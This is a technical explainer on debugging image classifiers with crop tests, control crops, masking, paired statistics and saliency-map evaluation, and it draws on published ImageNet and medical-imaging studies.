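Averaging raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.55 points, about 7% of the 21-point gap between the standard crop and the best of 324 crops. A good crop usually exists, but choosing the one on which the classifier was most confident lowered accuracy for all three classifiers.

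Even the modest gain from averaging depends partly on the true labels, because Taesiri and colleagues used a reduced set of crops that they had selected with the ReaL labels of the same photographs. An older method averages the predictions for five fixed crops and their mirror images. It needs no such selection and did slightly better for ResNet-50, at 77.43%.

A modified version of MEMO, a method that adjusts the classifier for each photograph, gave a similar gain. It makes 16 random crops, changes the network's weights so that the average prediction across the crops becomes more confident, and classifies the original photograph again. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 77.50%. The method may be useful in a product, but it is less suited to debugging because the adjusted network is no longer the one that made the error.

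Saliency maps allow crops to be chosen more selectively. *Look and Think Twice* (Cao and colleagues, 2015) fed the most salient regions back into the network that had produced the map and used the additional predictions to improve accuracy, according to Bargal and colleagues. This is close to a crop test, because the same network classifies both the full image and the crops. However, Rosenfeld and Ullman found that reusing the same network doesn't guarantee much of a gain.

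In *Guided Zoom*, a second network classifies the salient windows of the image. In one example from Bargal and colleagues, the first network labels a bird a yellow-throated vireo, but the second network's output for the windows favours the true class, the yellow-breasted chat. The method improved the accuracy of ResNet-101 on three datasets.

| Collection | ResNet-101 alone | *Guided Zoom*, top five classes |
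|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 89.1% |

Bargal and colleagues trained the second network, also a ResNet-101, on windows from photographs that the first had classified correctly. They wanted to check whether the evidence for a class resembles the evidence behind earlier correct answers. For debugging, this makes the cause of any improvement unclear. The windows may be well chosen, the second network may be better at classifying close-ups, and combining any two networks may cancel some of their individual mistakes.

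The source of the gain remains unclear. Bargal and colleagues don't report a run in which the first network labelled its own windows, which would show whether it can recognise the bird in a better crop. They also don't report a run in which the second network labelled randomly chosen windows, which would show whether the saliency maps contributed anything.

### Counting corrected and broken labels

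An accuracy gain is a net figure. The bird collection has about 6,000 test photographs, so a gain of 3.1 points means that *Guided Zoom* corrected roughly 190 more labels than it made wrong. It could have corrected 190 and made none wrong, or corrected 500 and made 310 wrong. In the second case, the windows would often be removing something the classifier needs.

An engineer can count the labels that cropping corrects and the labels it makes wrong by comparing the predictions for each image before and after cropping. Suppose a classifier labels 750 of 1,000 images correctly, and cropping corrects 60 wrong labels but makes 45 correct ones wrong. The classifier then labels 765 images correctly.

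| | Crop labelled correctly | Crop labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Full image labelled correctly** | 705 | 45 |
| **Full image labelled wrongly** | 60 | 190 |

Accuracy rises from 75.0% to 76.5%. If the engineer had cropped only the 250 errors, they would have found a 24% correction rate but missed that cropping also made 45 (6%) of the originally correct labels wrong.

McNemar's test checks whether the gain could be chance. It ignores the 895 images that were right both times or wrong both times. If cropping made no difference overall, each of the other 105 would be equally likely to be a correction or a breakage, like the toss of a coin. With b corrected labels and c broken ones, the test statistic is

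(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 45)² / (60 + 45) = 225 / 105 ≈ 2.1

This corresponds to p ≈ 0.14, so a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time if cropping had no overall effect. The improvement therefore isn't convincing. A split of 63 to 42 would give a test statistic of 4.2 and p ≈ 0.04.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the difference is about 1.0 percentage point with the paired counts, but it would be about 1.9 if the engineer treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of 1,000 images.

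On a large test set, a small net gain can be statistically significant even when cropping spoils many correct labels. At the same rates on 10,000 images, cropping would correct 600 wrong labels and spoil 450 correct ones. The statistic would be about 21, far beyond what chance would produce.

Published accuracy figures are sometimes enough to calculate the minimum number of correct labels that cropping made wrong. When Taesiri and colleagues used the label from whichever crop ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, its accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs fell by 2.51 percentage points. This rule must therefore have made at least 1,255 correct labels wrong, and more if it also corrected some.

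On ImageNet-A, the same rule raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.21% to 16.11%. But ResNet-50 had labelled only about 16 of the 7,500 photographs correctly with the standard crop, so there were very few correct labels the rule could have made wrong. Testing on a collection of a classifier's errors can show that cropping corrects some of them, but not whether the same crops would do more harm than good on ordinary photographs.

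Wrong dataset labels can distort the counts of both corrected and broken predicted labels. An engineer can check the dataset labels of only those images whose predicted label changed, including those that went from one wrong class to another. When the predicted label stayed the same, correcting the dataset label would make both predictions right or both wrong, so b and c wouldn't change.

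## When the label changes on the crop, what caused the change?

Cropping removes an object's surroundings, but it also enlarges the object, moves it closer to the centre, often sharpens it, sometimes stretches it, and puts new image borders around it. Any of these effects can change the label. In Winkler and colleagues' skin images, cropping eliminated more false alarms than the ink had caused, so removing the ink can't explain all of them. To find out which effect mattered, an engineer needs control crops that share some of these effects with the tested crop but not others.

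### Size

The usual training procedure enlarges objects more than the standard test preprocessing does. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out by how much. In training, the software picks a random rectangle that covers between about 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph and trims the edges. For a square photograph, the ratio between an object's size in testing and its size in training is

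r_test / r_train = σ × 256/224

where σ is the square root of the training rectangle's share of the area. The ratio averages about 0.80, and it can be as low as a third. A crop that keeps 80% of the picture's width therefore brings an object back to its average training size. That may correct the label even if the crop removes nothing that misled the classifier.

Many convolutional networks accept inputs of different sizes, so an engineer can enlarge the whole picture without cropping it. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel inputs and found that its accuracy was 77.0% at 224 pixels, peaked at 78.4% at 288 pixels and fell to 76.6% at 448 pixels. Doubling the image size therefore reduced accuracy slightly on average, though it could still help with a photograph in which the object is very small.

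Enlarging the full picture is a useful control, but it leaves out one effect of cropping. The last layers of a ResNet-50 average each feature over a 7×7 grid and compute the class scores from the averages. Suppose a dog covers a fifth of the grid, its cells contribute an average of 20 to the "dog" score, and the other cells contribute nothing. The score is then 0.2 × 20 = 4. On a crop filled by the dog it would be 20, even if the dog's features were no stronger than before. Enlarging the full picture leaves the dog with a fifth of the grid, so the score stays at 4. (Real cells also respond to their neighbours' pixels, so the arithmetic is only approximate.)

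The opposite control removes the surroundings without enlarging the object. The engineer places the crop on a plain 224×224 canvas, at the same size and position it had in the full image. If the label still changes, enlargement was not necessary for the change. However, a plain canvas is unusual input for the network, so it's worth trying more than one colour.

### Sharpness and shape

To test whether added detail changed the label, one can crop the same box from both the original file and the classifier's 224-pixel input. If only the crop from the original file gets the true label, the 224-pixel input probably had too little detail.

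There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The closest is a check in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, where Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) studied how small changes to a crop's boundary affect a network. They repeated the experiment with regions already 224 pixels wide, which needed no resizing, and got the same results. Resizing therefore didn't cause the instability they found, but the check doesn't measure what extra detail would do.

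There is also little evidence on the effect of shape. The training procedure that Touvron and colleagues describe varies the proportions of its random rectangles and stretches each one to a square, which exposes networks to mild distortion. Stretching a very tall or wide box may distort the object more than any training example did. To test whether this distortion changed the label, an engineer can compare the results for the stretched crop, a widened crop and a padded crop. Each version has its own side effects, so the result is most reassuring when all three agree.

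### Position

Cropping usually moves an object towards the centre, where photographers tend to put their subjects. Azulay and Weiss (2018) marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*). A network can do well on such pictures without learning to recognise a terrier in a corner.

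Much smaller movements can also change the label. Azulay and Weiss cut a random square from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then a second square one pixel further along the diagonal. The top label changed for about 6% of the photographs with one version of ResNet-50 and for 14% with another. When they shrank the photographs to 100 pixels and moved them by one pixel on a black canvas, the rates rose to 20% and 29%. A crop on a plain canvas is a similar input, so one result from the original-scale control is not enough to identify what caused the change.

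The cause is partly the way these networks shrink their feature maps. Many layers have a stride, meaning they skip positions. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. The response is lost if the eye is centred on an odd pixel. Blurring the feature maps before skipping positions reduces the problem, but Azulay and Weiss still found label changes about 15% of the time when they moved small pictures on a black canvas.

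Training with random crops doesn't solve this sensitivity to small shifts either, because the network becomes stable mainly for pictures that resemble its training data. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Misclassified photographs are probably less typical than average, so their labels may change more easily than those of photographs overall.

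Newer models have the same weakness, although some are more stable. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 256×256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel crop within them. They measured how often a random shift changed the label, and how often at least one allowed shift did. The table shows how often the label changed, calculated from their results. ConvNeXt-L is a recent convolutional network, and OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large image collections.

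| Model | Random shift, one pixel | Worst shift, one pixel | Worst shift, nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |

The last two columns apply to an engineer who adjusts a box until the label changes. The new label may also be wrong, so accidental corrections are less common than label changes, but the figures show that a single changed label can mean very little.

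### Exact boundaries

Moving a crop by one pixel also replaces a row or column of pixels at the border. Srivastava and colleagues classified every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, then checked whether moving the region by one pixel, or shrinking it by two pixels, changed the result from correct to incorrect or the reverse. They counted a result as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions.

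With ResNet, almost 2% of regions covering 80% of the picture's shorter side were fragile in this sense, compared with almost 8% of regions covering 20% of that side. The paper describes the second rate as eight times the first, but its own figures give a ratio of four. At the 20% size, about 0.4% of regions met a stricter test, in which the result had to flip with every possible small shrink.

The idea of a minimal image came from research on people. It is a small part of a picture that people can still recognise, but that most fail to recognise once it is slightly smaller. To compare people with networks, Srivastava and colleagues took 40 regions that a network had classified correctly, along with slightly altered versions that it had classified incorrectly. Separate groups of 20 people labelled the two versions. People's success rates differed by an average of 14.5% between the two versions,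 while the networks' confidence differed by 56%.

These two figures measure different things, and the researchers had chosen the pairs because the network failed on one image in each. The comparison shows that people mostly do not share the network's failures, but it is a poor measure of which is more fragile overall. On six pictures from the earlier human research, networks had an average of 13.4 minimal images and people 5.3, but the networks' count came from an exhaustive search that would have been impractical with people. The locations of the minimal images are more informative than the counts. The human and network ones overlapped by less than 6%. The human ones centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while some of the networks' consisted mostly of background.

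Srivastava and colleagues also separated the effects of border changes from those of movement alone, using a small network and the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures. When they moved a 12-pixel picture around a black canvas, 75% of one-pixel shifts changed the label. Pooling features over a much larger area, which makes the network less sensitive to their position, reduced this to 10%. The same change barely helped with 12-pixel crops, about 65% of which remained fragile, because pooling can't restore features that the border has cut off.

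In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) found similar sudden drops. They measured how confidently networks recognised 32-pixel pictures from their best patch as the patch shrank two pixels at a time. For 3,492 of 5,000 pictures, a single step reduced confidence in the true class by more than 0.5. But they trained a separate network for each patch size, so part of a drop may come from switching networks, and two pixels is a large step in a picture that small.

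Moving the box by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically tests whether the crop's exact boundary caused the label change. This takes only 25 crops, including the original. If 24 get the same label, the exact boundary is an unlikely explanation. If only 13 do, the classifier is close to a tie, and the label of any one crop is almost arbitrary.

Random crops of the same area and shape test whether the map's choice of region mattered. If half of them also produce the true label, there is little evidence that it did. It helps to record which objects each random crop contains, because a crop that includes most of the same region is a poor control.

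### Context

Removing the background usually lowers accuracy. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) using ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. The images with same-class backgrounds serve as a control because they are edited the same way but still have a background that suits the object.

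A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Pasting the object onto a background from another picture of the same class reduced accuracy to 82.3%, and using a background from a random class reduced it to 76.3%. Only the six-point difference between the same-class and random-class backgrounds measures the loss of a suitable background. The first 13.9 points come from cutting, pasting and losing the object's own surroundings. Without the same-class control, the background would have seemed more than three times as important.

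Xiao and colleagues estimated that networks trained directly on the nine classes needed the background to label about 35% of the pictures correctly. Backgrounds caused errors in far fewer pictures. If that holds more widely, misleading backgrounds explain only a small share of errors, but a crop test is well suited to finding those errors.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on the full range of ImageNet classes. When they cut objects out along their outlines and placed them on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points. Taesiri and colleagues had found a smaller loss when they kept everything inside the object's bounding box, perhaps because a rectangle, like most crops, still contains some of the surroundings.

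Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes, using the weights of ten classifiers to measure how closely two classes were related. Every model's accuracy fell as the backgrounds became less related to the object, by about 9 to 19 points from the most related to the least. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with buildings or other human surroundings, had the opposite effect.

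The same study offers some evidence that a network can detect an object and still label the image as something else. In a vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues decoded the class that each patch favoured just before the final prediction. In some errors, many patches favoured the object's class, but the final label was a different one. Giving the patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though the team measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the correction. Cropping to the object could help with such errors by removing the patches that favour something else, without making the object easier to recognise.

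### Cropping and masking side by side

Masking the suspected region avoids most of the problems above because everything else keeps its original size and position, but something has to fill the masked region. Dabkowski and Gal show an extreme case in which a mask with faint, carefully chosen variations stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat, even though a person can hardly see the change. This is why their score for saliency maps uses crops. Filling the region with a blurred copy makes such tricks harder, but leaves most of the evidence in place in pictures made up of large smooth areas, such as a seashore. A flat colour can add evidence, as in their example of green, which can suggest grass.

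In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how much the filler matters. Missingness bias is a change in prediction caused by the way a region was removed, not by the loss of its content. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and ran a ResNet-50 on the images with more and more patches blacked out. They removed the patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first.

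The ResNet's label changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the new labels had little to do with the original ones. With half of the patches gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares better than anything in the photographs. The model labeled one flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

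A vision transformer can avoid the filler. It turns each image patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and its layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore removed a region by leaving out its tokens. The small transformer ViT-S usually kept its original label even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Their main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each.

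The bias also affects tests of saliency maps. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a method that scores regions by switching many combinations of them on and off. When they made LIME maps for the ResNet with eight different filler colours, the maps agreed with each other little more than random maps did. Removing the top-scoring regions changed the label no faster than removing random ones. With ViT-S and dropped tokens, the model's own map did clearly better than a random map on this removal test. An engineer who masks a region of a ResNet's input should therefore also mask an unimportant region of the same size and shape. If both masks change the label, the filler is a likely cause.

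Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half of the patches blacked out largely removed the bias, but a retrained network may not make the error under investigation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a lighter remedy that fits a linear correction to the class scores, using pairs of predictions for clean and masked pictures. This leaves the network unchanged, but according to the paper, the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

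Token dropping can also help to find spurious cues. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop one token at a time and record how much the probability of the true class falls:

Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_−k

Here ŷ is the probability with all 196 tokens and ŷ_−k the probability without token k. They then use a hand-drawn box around the object to compute two ratios. The first divides the average influence of the tokens outside the box by the average inside it, and the second divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object.

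Having both ratios helps when the cue is small. Suppose the average influence is 0.0005 outside the box and 0.002 inside. One token outside covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.03, while the strongest token inside has 0.01. The ratio of averages is 0.25, which looks harmless, but the ratio of maxima is 3. Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture but different training relied on such cues to different degrees, and that watermarks and background artefacts were common sources of these cues in ImageNet.

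The procedure used by Kang and colleagues covers only correctly classified pictures. To adapt it to an error, one would naturally measure the probability of the wrong class instead. Dropping one token at a time also underestimates any cue that covers several patches, because the rest of the cue remains visible. A high ratio isn't always a fault, since they count everything outside the box as incidental, including surroundings that a person might reasonably use.

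For a convolutional network, it makes sense to run both a crop that excludes the suspected region and a mask that covers it. Cropping enlarges and recentres the object but needs no filler, while masking needs filler but leaves the object's size and position unchanged. If both give the same new label, neither enlargement nor filler can easily explain the agreement.

### Pasting the region into other images

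A test in the opposite direction adds the suspected region to new photographs that the model already labels correctly. Pasting also has side effects, as the results from ImageNet-9 suggest. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controls for these by cutting each object out, pasting it back onto its own surroundings, and checking whether the classifier still gives as many correct answers.

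Li applied this check to 20 classifiers and excluded any whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On one set of photographs 18 passed, but on a second set only 14 did, because pasting alone made a noticeable difference for the other six. The check compares totals, so a classifier could pass if pasting corrected as many labels as it made wrong.

The result also depends on which photographs receive the pasted region. Another 20 classifiers had to name objects from eight broad categories on eight kinds of background. Compared with plain grey, a background of buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 percentage points, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Because the same background can affect one kind of object much more than another, the photographs should show the class the model got wrong. The engineer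 should also pick them at random. Xiao and colleagues found that, for 87.5% of objects, they could find a background that made the model predict the background's class, so a few hand-picked successes would be weak evidence.

### Testing the dog and the bicycle

In the invented example of a dog beside a bicycle, the classifier predicted "bicycle" for the full image and "dog" for a crop around the dog. Two explanations remained, that the bicycle had outscored the dog or that the dog had been too small. Suppose the classifier is a ResNet-50 and the dog's box is 100 pixels wide in the 224-pixel input. The engineer runs the controls and gets the following results, which are also invented.

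| Input | "Bicycle" | "Dog" | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.70 | 0.10 | The original error |
| Dog crop, enlarged | 0.05 | 0.80 | The result to explain |
| Full image, enlarged 2.2 times | 0.66 | 0.14 | A larger dog is not enough |
| Dog crop from the 224-pixel input, enlarged | 0.06 | 0.76 | Added detail is not necessary |
| Dog crop at its original scale and position | 0.04 | 0.55 | Neither enlargement nor recentring is necessary |
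| 24 crops shifted by one or two pixels | 0.04–0.07 | 0.74–0.83 | The exact boundary hardly matters |
| Bicycle masked with grey, blur or copied pavement | 0.02–0.05 | 0.41–0.52 | Removing the bicycle is enough, whatever the filler |
| Equal area of wall masked with grey | 0.69 | 0.11 | A mask alone doesn't change the label |

Both boxes are nearly square, so stretching is not a concern. The engineer also takes 50 random crops of the same size and shape as the dog crop. The classifier labels only six of them "dog", and all six contain most of the dog and almost none of the bicycle. Cropping alone therefore does not explain the correction.

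Competition between the classes still explains the label, but it may involve more than the softmax. If masking the bicycle had only eliminated that class and left all the other scores unchanged, the dog's probability would have risen to 0.33, but it rose to between 0.41 and 0.52. The dog's raw score also increased by 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the filler, so something in the masked area had been lowering it.

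Size also remains part of the explanation, but a smaller part. Enlarging the crop raised the probability from 0.55 to 0.80 (0.76 without the added detail), although the label was already correct at the original scale. Some of that increase may come from replacing the plain canvas with a picture that fills the frame.

The mask over the bicycle also covered the pavement between its wheels, so the engineer cuts out the bicycle along its outline and pastes it beside the dog in 40 other photographs that the classifier had labelled "dog". The label changes to "bicycle" in 18 of them. Pasting a chair of the same size in the same places changes the label in 2, and cutting out a piece of each photograph's own background and pasting it back changes it in 1. The bicycle can therefore change the label without the pavement, and pasting by itself explains few of the changes.

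If the classifier had labelled the enlarged full image "dog" with the bicycle still in view, the dog's small size would have been the better explanation, and the engineer could have tested other photographs of small dogs without bicycles. If it had labelled half of the shifted crops "bicycle", the first crop's label would have been mostly luck.

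## Can the map, and the person reading it, be trusted to find the fault?

Control crops help to explain why a label changed, but they are little use if the map highlights the wrong region. A map can highlight a region that does not affect the model's output, or leave out the region that caused the error. Covering the highlighted region will usually expose the first mistake, but the engineer may never test a region that the map left out. To measure how often maps fail, researchers plant known faults in models.

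### Artefacts planted in bird photographs

Planting a cue is not enough, because a network may learn the task without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by making everything else in the picture useless. For each experiment they took photographs of two bird species that networks easily confuse, then did the following:

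1. They kept or flipped each photograph's label at random, so the bird no longer predicted the label.
2. They altered part of every photograph that now had the first label, by blurring it, brightening it, shifting its colours, or adding noise or a watermark. They left the other photographs alone.
3. They trained a ResNet-34 from scratch on the result.

A network that ignores the alteration can only guess. Of 100 networks, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on new pictures, so these must have used it. A correct map should then place nearly all of its saliency in the area of the alteration. Zhou and colleagues measured this share as

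Attr% = Σ |s_i| over the area of the alteration / Σ |s_i| over the whole picture

where s_i is the map's value at pixel i. They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. None came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered an average of 40% of the picture. A random map would have scored 40%.

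Those averages imply that SHAP gave a pixel inside the area about 3.3 times as much saliency as a pixel outside it. That may be enough to guide the placement of a box near the artefact, but an engineer could not tell from such a map whether the network used only the artefact.

SHAP's success also depended heavily on the kind of artefact. As the networks became more accurate during training, only SHAP's maps for watermarks shifted steadily towards the artefact. These maps also improved as the watermark became easier to see, while the other methods showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need maps for artefacts that are hard to see.

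The maps were often better at locating a watermark than at showing where one was missing. A network can label a picture negative because it has no watermark, and the correct map would highlight the empty place where the watermark should have been. Crop tests have the same weakness, since there is no watermark to crop to or cover. An engineer would have to suspect the watermark, paste it in and see whether the label changes.

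### Cues that the user does not know about

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In each contaminated training set, the cue appeared with one class. For instance, the hospital tag marked the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

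The researchers directly tested whether each model relied on a cue. They took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and measured how often the model switched its label to the class associated with the cue. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue. Models that switched less than 10% of the time, for every cue and class, counted as normal.

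For pictures with the tag, the researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They measured structural similarity, which estimates how alike two images look. Two random images score close to 0, and the researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In each cell of the table, the first number is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a model that ignored it.

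| Map | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

If the maps were a good test of whether a classifier relies on the tag, the first number would be much higher than the second. For dog breeds the two are close, and for the input gradient the first is lower. An engineer who saw a bright tag on the map would suspect the dog classifier whether or not it used the tag. The tag's sharp edges may produce high saliency in any network.

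Adding the tag and running the model again easily separates the two kinds of model, at over 85% against under 10%, though the gap is partly due to the researchers having used this same test to sort the models. A map that highlights the tag is a good reason to run the test, but is not a good substitute for it.

A model's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect, and all the methods did poorly at showing it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur has no outline that a person would notice on a map.

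Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an engineer who has only pictures without the tag. On these pictures, they compared the maps from a model that relied on the tag with those from a normal model, and concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer. The similarity scores support this less clearly than one might expect. For three of the four methods they were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. The conclusion still seems right, because an engineer has no normal version of the model to compare with, and a map of a picture without the tag cannot mark the tag.

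Someone who starts from a wrong label is often better placed than this engineer, because the misclassified picture probably contains whatever misled the model.

### Better models with worse maps

People often judge a saliency map by whether it covers the region an expert would use. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether this overlap predicts how well a model works on new data.

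One task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or from the back. In the training set, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays of one view, and in the test set they mostly had the other. A network that relies on the view will therefore score many healthy test patients above sick ones. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.20, where guessing would give 0.5. Without the planted correlation, it reached 0.76.

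Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and Viviano and colleagues used these boxes to train networks in several other ways, one of which was to shuffle the pixels outside the boxes. ActDiff penalises a network if such shuffling changes its internal representation of the picture, and GradMask penalises input gradients outside the box. The researchers then selected the most salient pixels, equal in number to the pixels in the box, and divided the area where this selection overlapped the box by the combined area of both. The table gives averages over ten networks. The occlusion maps come from covering the picture patch by patch.

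| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pixels outside the box shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from far below chance to the highest value, although its maps matched the boxes slightly less well. GradMask gave the best overlap with the input gradient, but its networks did no better than guessing.

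A second task, detecting enlarged hearts with the hospital as the planted cue, gave more mixed results. ActDiff and GradMask improved the AUC slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73 and 0.74, and raised the overlap for the input gradient from 0.40 to 0.62 and 0.57. Shuffling the pixels outside the expected region gave the best AUC, 0.77, but the maps of those networks marked the patients' shoulders even more than before. When Viviano and colleagues compared all their networks, they found that higher overlap went with higher AUC only in an artificial dataset, not in either X-ray task. In that dataset, the networks counted crosses and the misleading cue was a box in a corner.

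One explanation is that a spurious cue can occupy the same part of the image as the evidence for the label. When Viviano and colleagues compared average X-rays of ill and healthy patients in the training data for pneumonia, the difference between views appeared in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso. A network could therefore rely on the view while using only the lung pixels. Its saliency map would look right, and a crop of the lungs would keep both the cue and the label.

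Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from small medical datasets whose training and test data differ greatly. The overlaps for pneumonia are also so low that small differences determine the ranking of methods. Even so, the results weaken the case for treating a sensible-looking map as evidence of a sound model.

### A limit on two popular kinds of map

The experiments do not show whether a better-designed map would avoid these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on every method that has two properties designers often regard as strengths.

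The first property is completeness. The values Φ_j that the method gives to the features of an input x must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline:

Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The baseline X can be a black image or a sample of training images. The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature,

f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p)

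then Φ_j must equal the value that feature j would get from f_j alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the picture.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the output would change if one feature changed a little, and has only the attribution to go by. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting a change when there is one, and specificity the worst-case probability of correctly reporting no change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any rule based on the attribution,

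specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "it changes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule is guaranteed to achieve a better trade-off. The same limit applies to other pairs of behaviours, such as a rising output and a falling one.

The theorem has two assumptions:

- **About the data.** The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
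- **About the model.** The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question, inside that range, with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary networks built with ReLU meet this condition.

An invented example shows the idea behind the proof. Let a model's score depend only on the brightness of one patch, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The patch has a brightness of 0.6 and the baseline is black. Consider three models, all with a score of 0 for black:

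- The first model's score rises to 3 at a brightness of 0.4 and then stays there.
- The second model's score is five times the brightness, so it is 3 at 0.6 and still rising.
- The third model's score rises to 4 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls, passing 3 at 0.6.

Completeness requires all three to have the same attribution, 3, even though brightening the patch slightly would leave the first score unchanged, raise the second and lower the third.

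In this example the attribution correctly predicts the effect of painting the patch black, because black is the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover that question, and the prediction can fail when two regions interact. Suppose a picture contains a seal and a boat, and a model's score for "killer whale" is 3 if either is visible and 0 otherwise. A Shapley value averages a region's effect over both orders of adding the regions. Whichever comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5. Now suppose a second model gives a score of 3 only if both are visible. Whichever region comes second then adds 3, so each again gets 1.5. The maps are identical, but a crop of the seal alone would score 3 with the first model and 0 with the second.

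The theorem does not cover the input gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME or RISE. It does not cover Grad-CAM either, because its values need not add up to a difference in score. These methods may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes, but they expect it to fail for questions about a wider range, and a crop is a very large change.

The researchers also tested real networks, since ordinary training might avoid the worst cases. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.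 Single pixels are a severe test for images, and the result may not carry over to regions large enough to crop.

### What a crop adds to the map

The theorem limits conclusions drawn from an attribution alone. A crop test runs the model on the altered picture, so its result doesn't depend on the map being right. But the result applies only to that crop. Even if an engineer divides a picture into a 14×14 grid of patches and considers only rectangles made of whole patches, there are 11,025 possible crops. Testing one doesn't establish the results for the rest, although neighbouring crops will often give the same result.

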